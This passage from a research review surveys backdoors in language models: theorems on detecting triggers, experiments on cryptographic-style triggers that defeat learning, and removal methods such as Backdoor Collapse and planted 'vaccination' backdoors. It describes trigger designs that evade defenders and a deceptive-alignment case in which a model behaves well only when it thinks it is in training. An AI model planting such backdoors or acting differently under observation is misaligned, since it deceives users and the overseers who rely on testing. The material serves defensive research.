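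#### Experiments on four models

Kaneko tested the result with two secret rules for lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the first, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the second, a list is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

Under the second rule, a small change to a list can change whether it is a trigger. For example, a shorter list of 700, 20 and 300, with weights 5, 900 and 77, has a weighted sum of 44,600. The remainder is 568, so the list is a trigger. Changing the 20 to 21 gives a remainder of 444, so the new list isn't a trigger.

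The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggers, along with non-triggers. The defender fine-tuned a copy of the same original model on the same number of labelled examples to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, a task on which random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Model | One-position rule: attacker | One-position rule: defender | Weighted-sum rule: attacker | Weighted-sum rule: defender |
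|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both sides learned only the first rule. The attacker's models were still 82% to 87% accurate on the second rule's training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning anything that worked on new lists. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, but even at that length the second rule is too hard for the gradient-based training that attackers use.

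Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84% for sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for the word pattern.

#### Getting the first examples

The theorem is little help when the trigger is a single fixed string, because a defender who has labelled examples of the trigger has already found it. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide such examples. Defenders may get them from an incident or from testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. The theorem shows only that once defenders have enough examples, working out the rule is no harder than planting it was.

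One experiment measured how many more examples a defender needs when it starts with none. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. When the defender received correct labels, the attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to bring their error down to 5%. Kaneko then had the defender use Piccolo, an existing trigger search, to propose inputs, and labelled them by running the backdoored model. The defender needed no more examples than before when the trigger had one or two strings, but roughly three times as many when it had three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

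Training data leaked by the model might be another source. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner collects strings that the model has memorized, and a defender could label them by running the model on them, as Kaneko did with Piccolo's proposals.

### Recognising the trigger when someone uses it

A defender could also wait for the attacker to supply the trigger. In the game that Christiano and colleagues analyse, the defender receives a function and one input, and has to tell whether the function is the original and the input is random, or the function has a backdoor and the input is its trigger. As before, the backdoored function may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

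Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of possible functions is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For functions that accept exactly one key, the VC dimension is 1, because no such function accepts two keys. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

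Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/(VC dimension). The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss the inputs on which the backdoor changes the output, so the new function should resemble the original. The defender repeats this many times and flags the given input if the new functions' majority vote on it differs from the suspect function's output.

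Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most about a 20% chance of containing an affected input, which is low enough for the vote to outweigh. With enough votes, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. A rarer trigger is harder for testers to find before release, but easier for this defence to detect when an attacker uses it, because the defender can use larger samples that are still unlikely to contain it.

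The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, which makes the defence efficient. The reverse does not hold, since some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn.

Decision trees show how a defender can avoid learning altogether. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 30 with probability at most 1 in 2³⁰. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf that deep is below one in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be at a deep leaf, so the defender can run the tree once on each input and flag any input that reaches such a leaf.

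Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses how the function computes its answer. An equivalent defence for the corner network would raise the alarm when a unit fires that almost never fires on ordinary inputs. Their paper also gives an example where this idea fails, a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, written so that every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. No gate ever does anything unusual, so the defender would have to rewrite the formula before the backdoor became visible.

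Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect some backdoors that attackers create by means other than poisoning.

The positive results also depend on the trigger being random. ARC considers a model that behaves well whenever it concludes that it is in training. This model's trigger isn't random, and a new model trained to imitate the model might develop the same behaviour. ARC therefore doubts that learning and voting would work in this case, and hopes that a mechanistic defence could recognise how the model reaches its conclusion.

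### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A programmer can rewrite the branch in the one-key program without knowing *K*, then run the checker again to confirm that the leak is gone. Researchers have tried to repair networks in a similar way, though they have no checker to confirm the result. Ordinary retraining often fails to remove a trigger. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, the planted behaviour survived standard safety training.

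Some methods still need to reconstruct a trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) finds that in a family of image models, the weight changes that create a backdoor are separate from those that support normal tasks. When the attack is known, the paper's method removes the backdoor almost completely and keeps 96% of normal accuracy on average. Otherwise, it relies on a reverse-engineered trigger.

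#### Adding known backdoors

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, remove an unknown backdoor by first adding two of their own. They train the suspect model to give a harmless fixed answer, "What can I say", to their two triggers, while pushing the model's internal values for those triggers closer together. They found that the unknown trigger's internal values tend to move to the same place, so it starts to produce the harmless answer too. They then train the model to respond normally to their own triggers, and the unknown trigger usually loses its effect as well.

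They tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that classify the sentiment of sentences. The unknown trigger was a single word, a phrase or a passage from Shakespeare. Before treatment, the triggers worked on average 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Afterwards they worked 4.41% of the time on average across the three models, and 9.2% in the worst case. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone left average success rates of 41% to 90%. Normal accuracy changed little. The method also worked on backdoors planted by editing the weights or manipulating the model's rewards, leaving a success rate of at most 8.25%.

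An average attack success rate of 4.41% may still be too high if the attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure how well the treatment worked on a particular model.

#### Removing one backdoor and watching the others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studies how removing one backdoor affects others in the same model. It uses six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. For example, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" makes a model continue in French. The other triggers switch the text to German, make it positive or negative, put it in capitals or lowercase, or make the model produce "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

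Backdoors were removed by briefly training the model on text in which the trigger appears but the original text continues. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that change capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact. Training for equally long on text without triggers had no effect on any of the backdoors, so the model wasn't just forgetting.

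The two fixed sentences were the exception, and kept working almost every time after any of the other six was removed. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detects this kind of backdoor best, so the two approaches may complement each other.

Bouger and colleagues also measured how much removing each backdoor changed the activity in every part of the network. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another if it changed activity in a similar way to removing that other backdoor directly. In the Llama and Qwen models, the more the two sets of changes differed, the more often the other backdoor still worked, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match in ranking). The suppression usually set in abruptly once the changes were similar enough.

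The French and German backdoors in the Gaperon models dated from pretraining, but removing one still removed the other. Removing a lowercase backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened both. Bouger and colleagues therefore propose that developers plant and then remove their own backdoors, as a kind of vaccination, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker has planted.

Each of the eight triggers was three rare words in the middle of ordinary text. The models may have learned only to ignore strings of that form, in which case a trigger of a different length or kind could survive. Bouger and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about the method could design a backdoor whose removal requires very different changes in the network.
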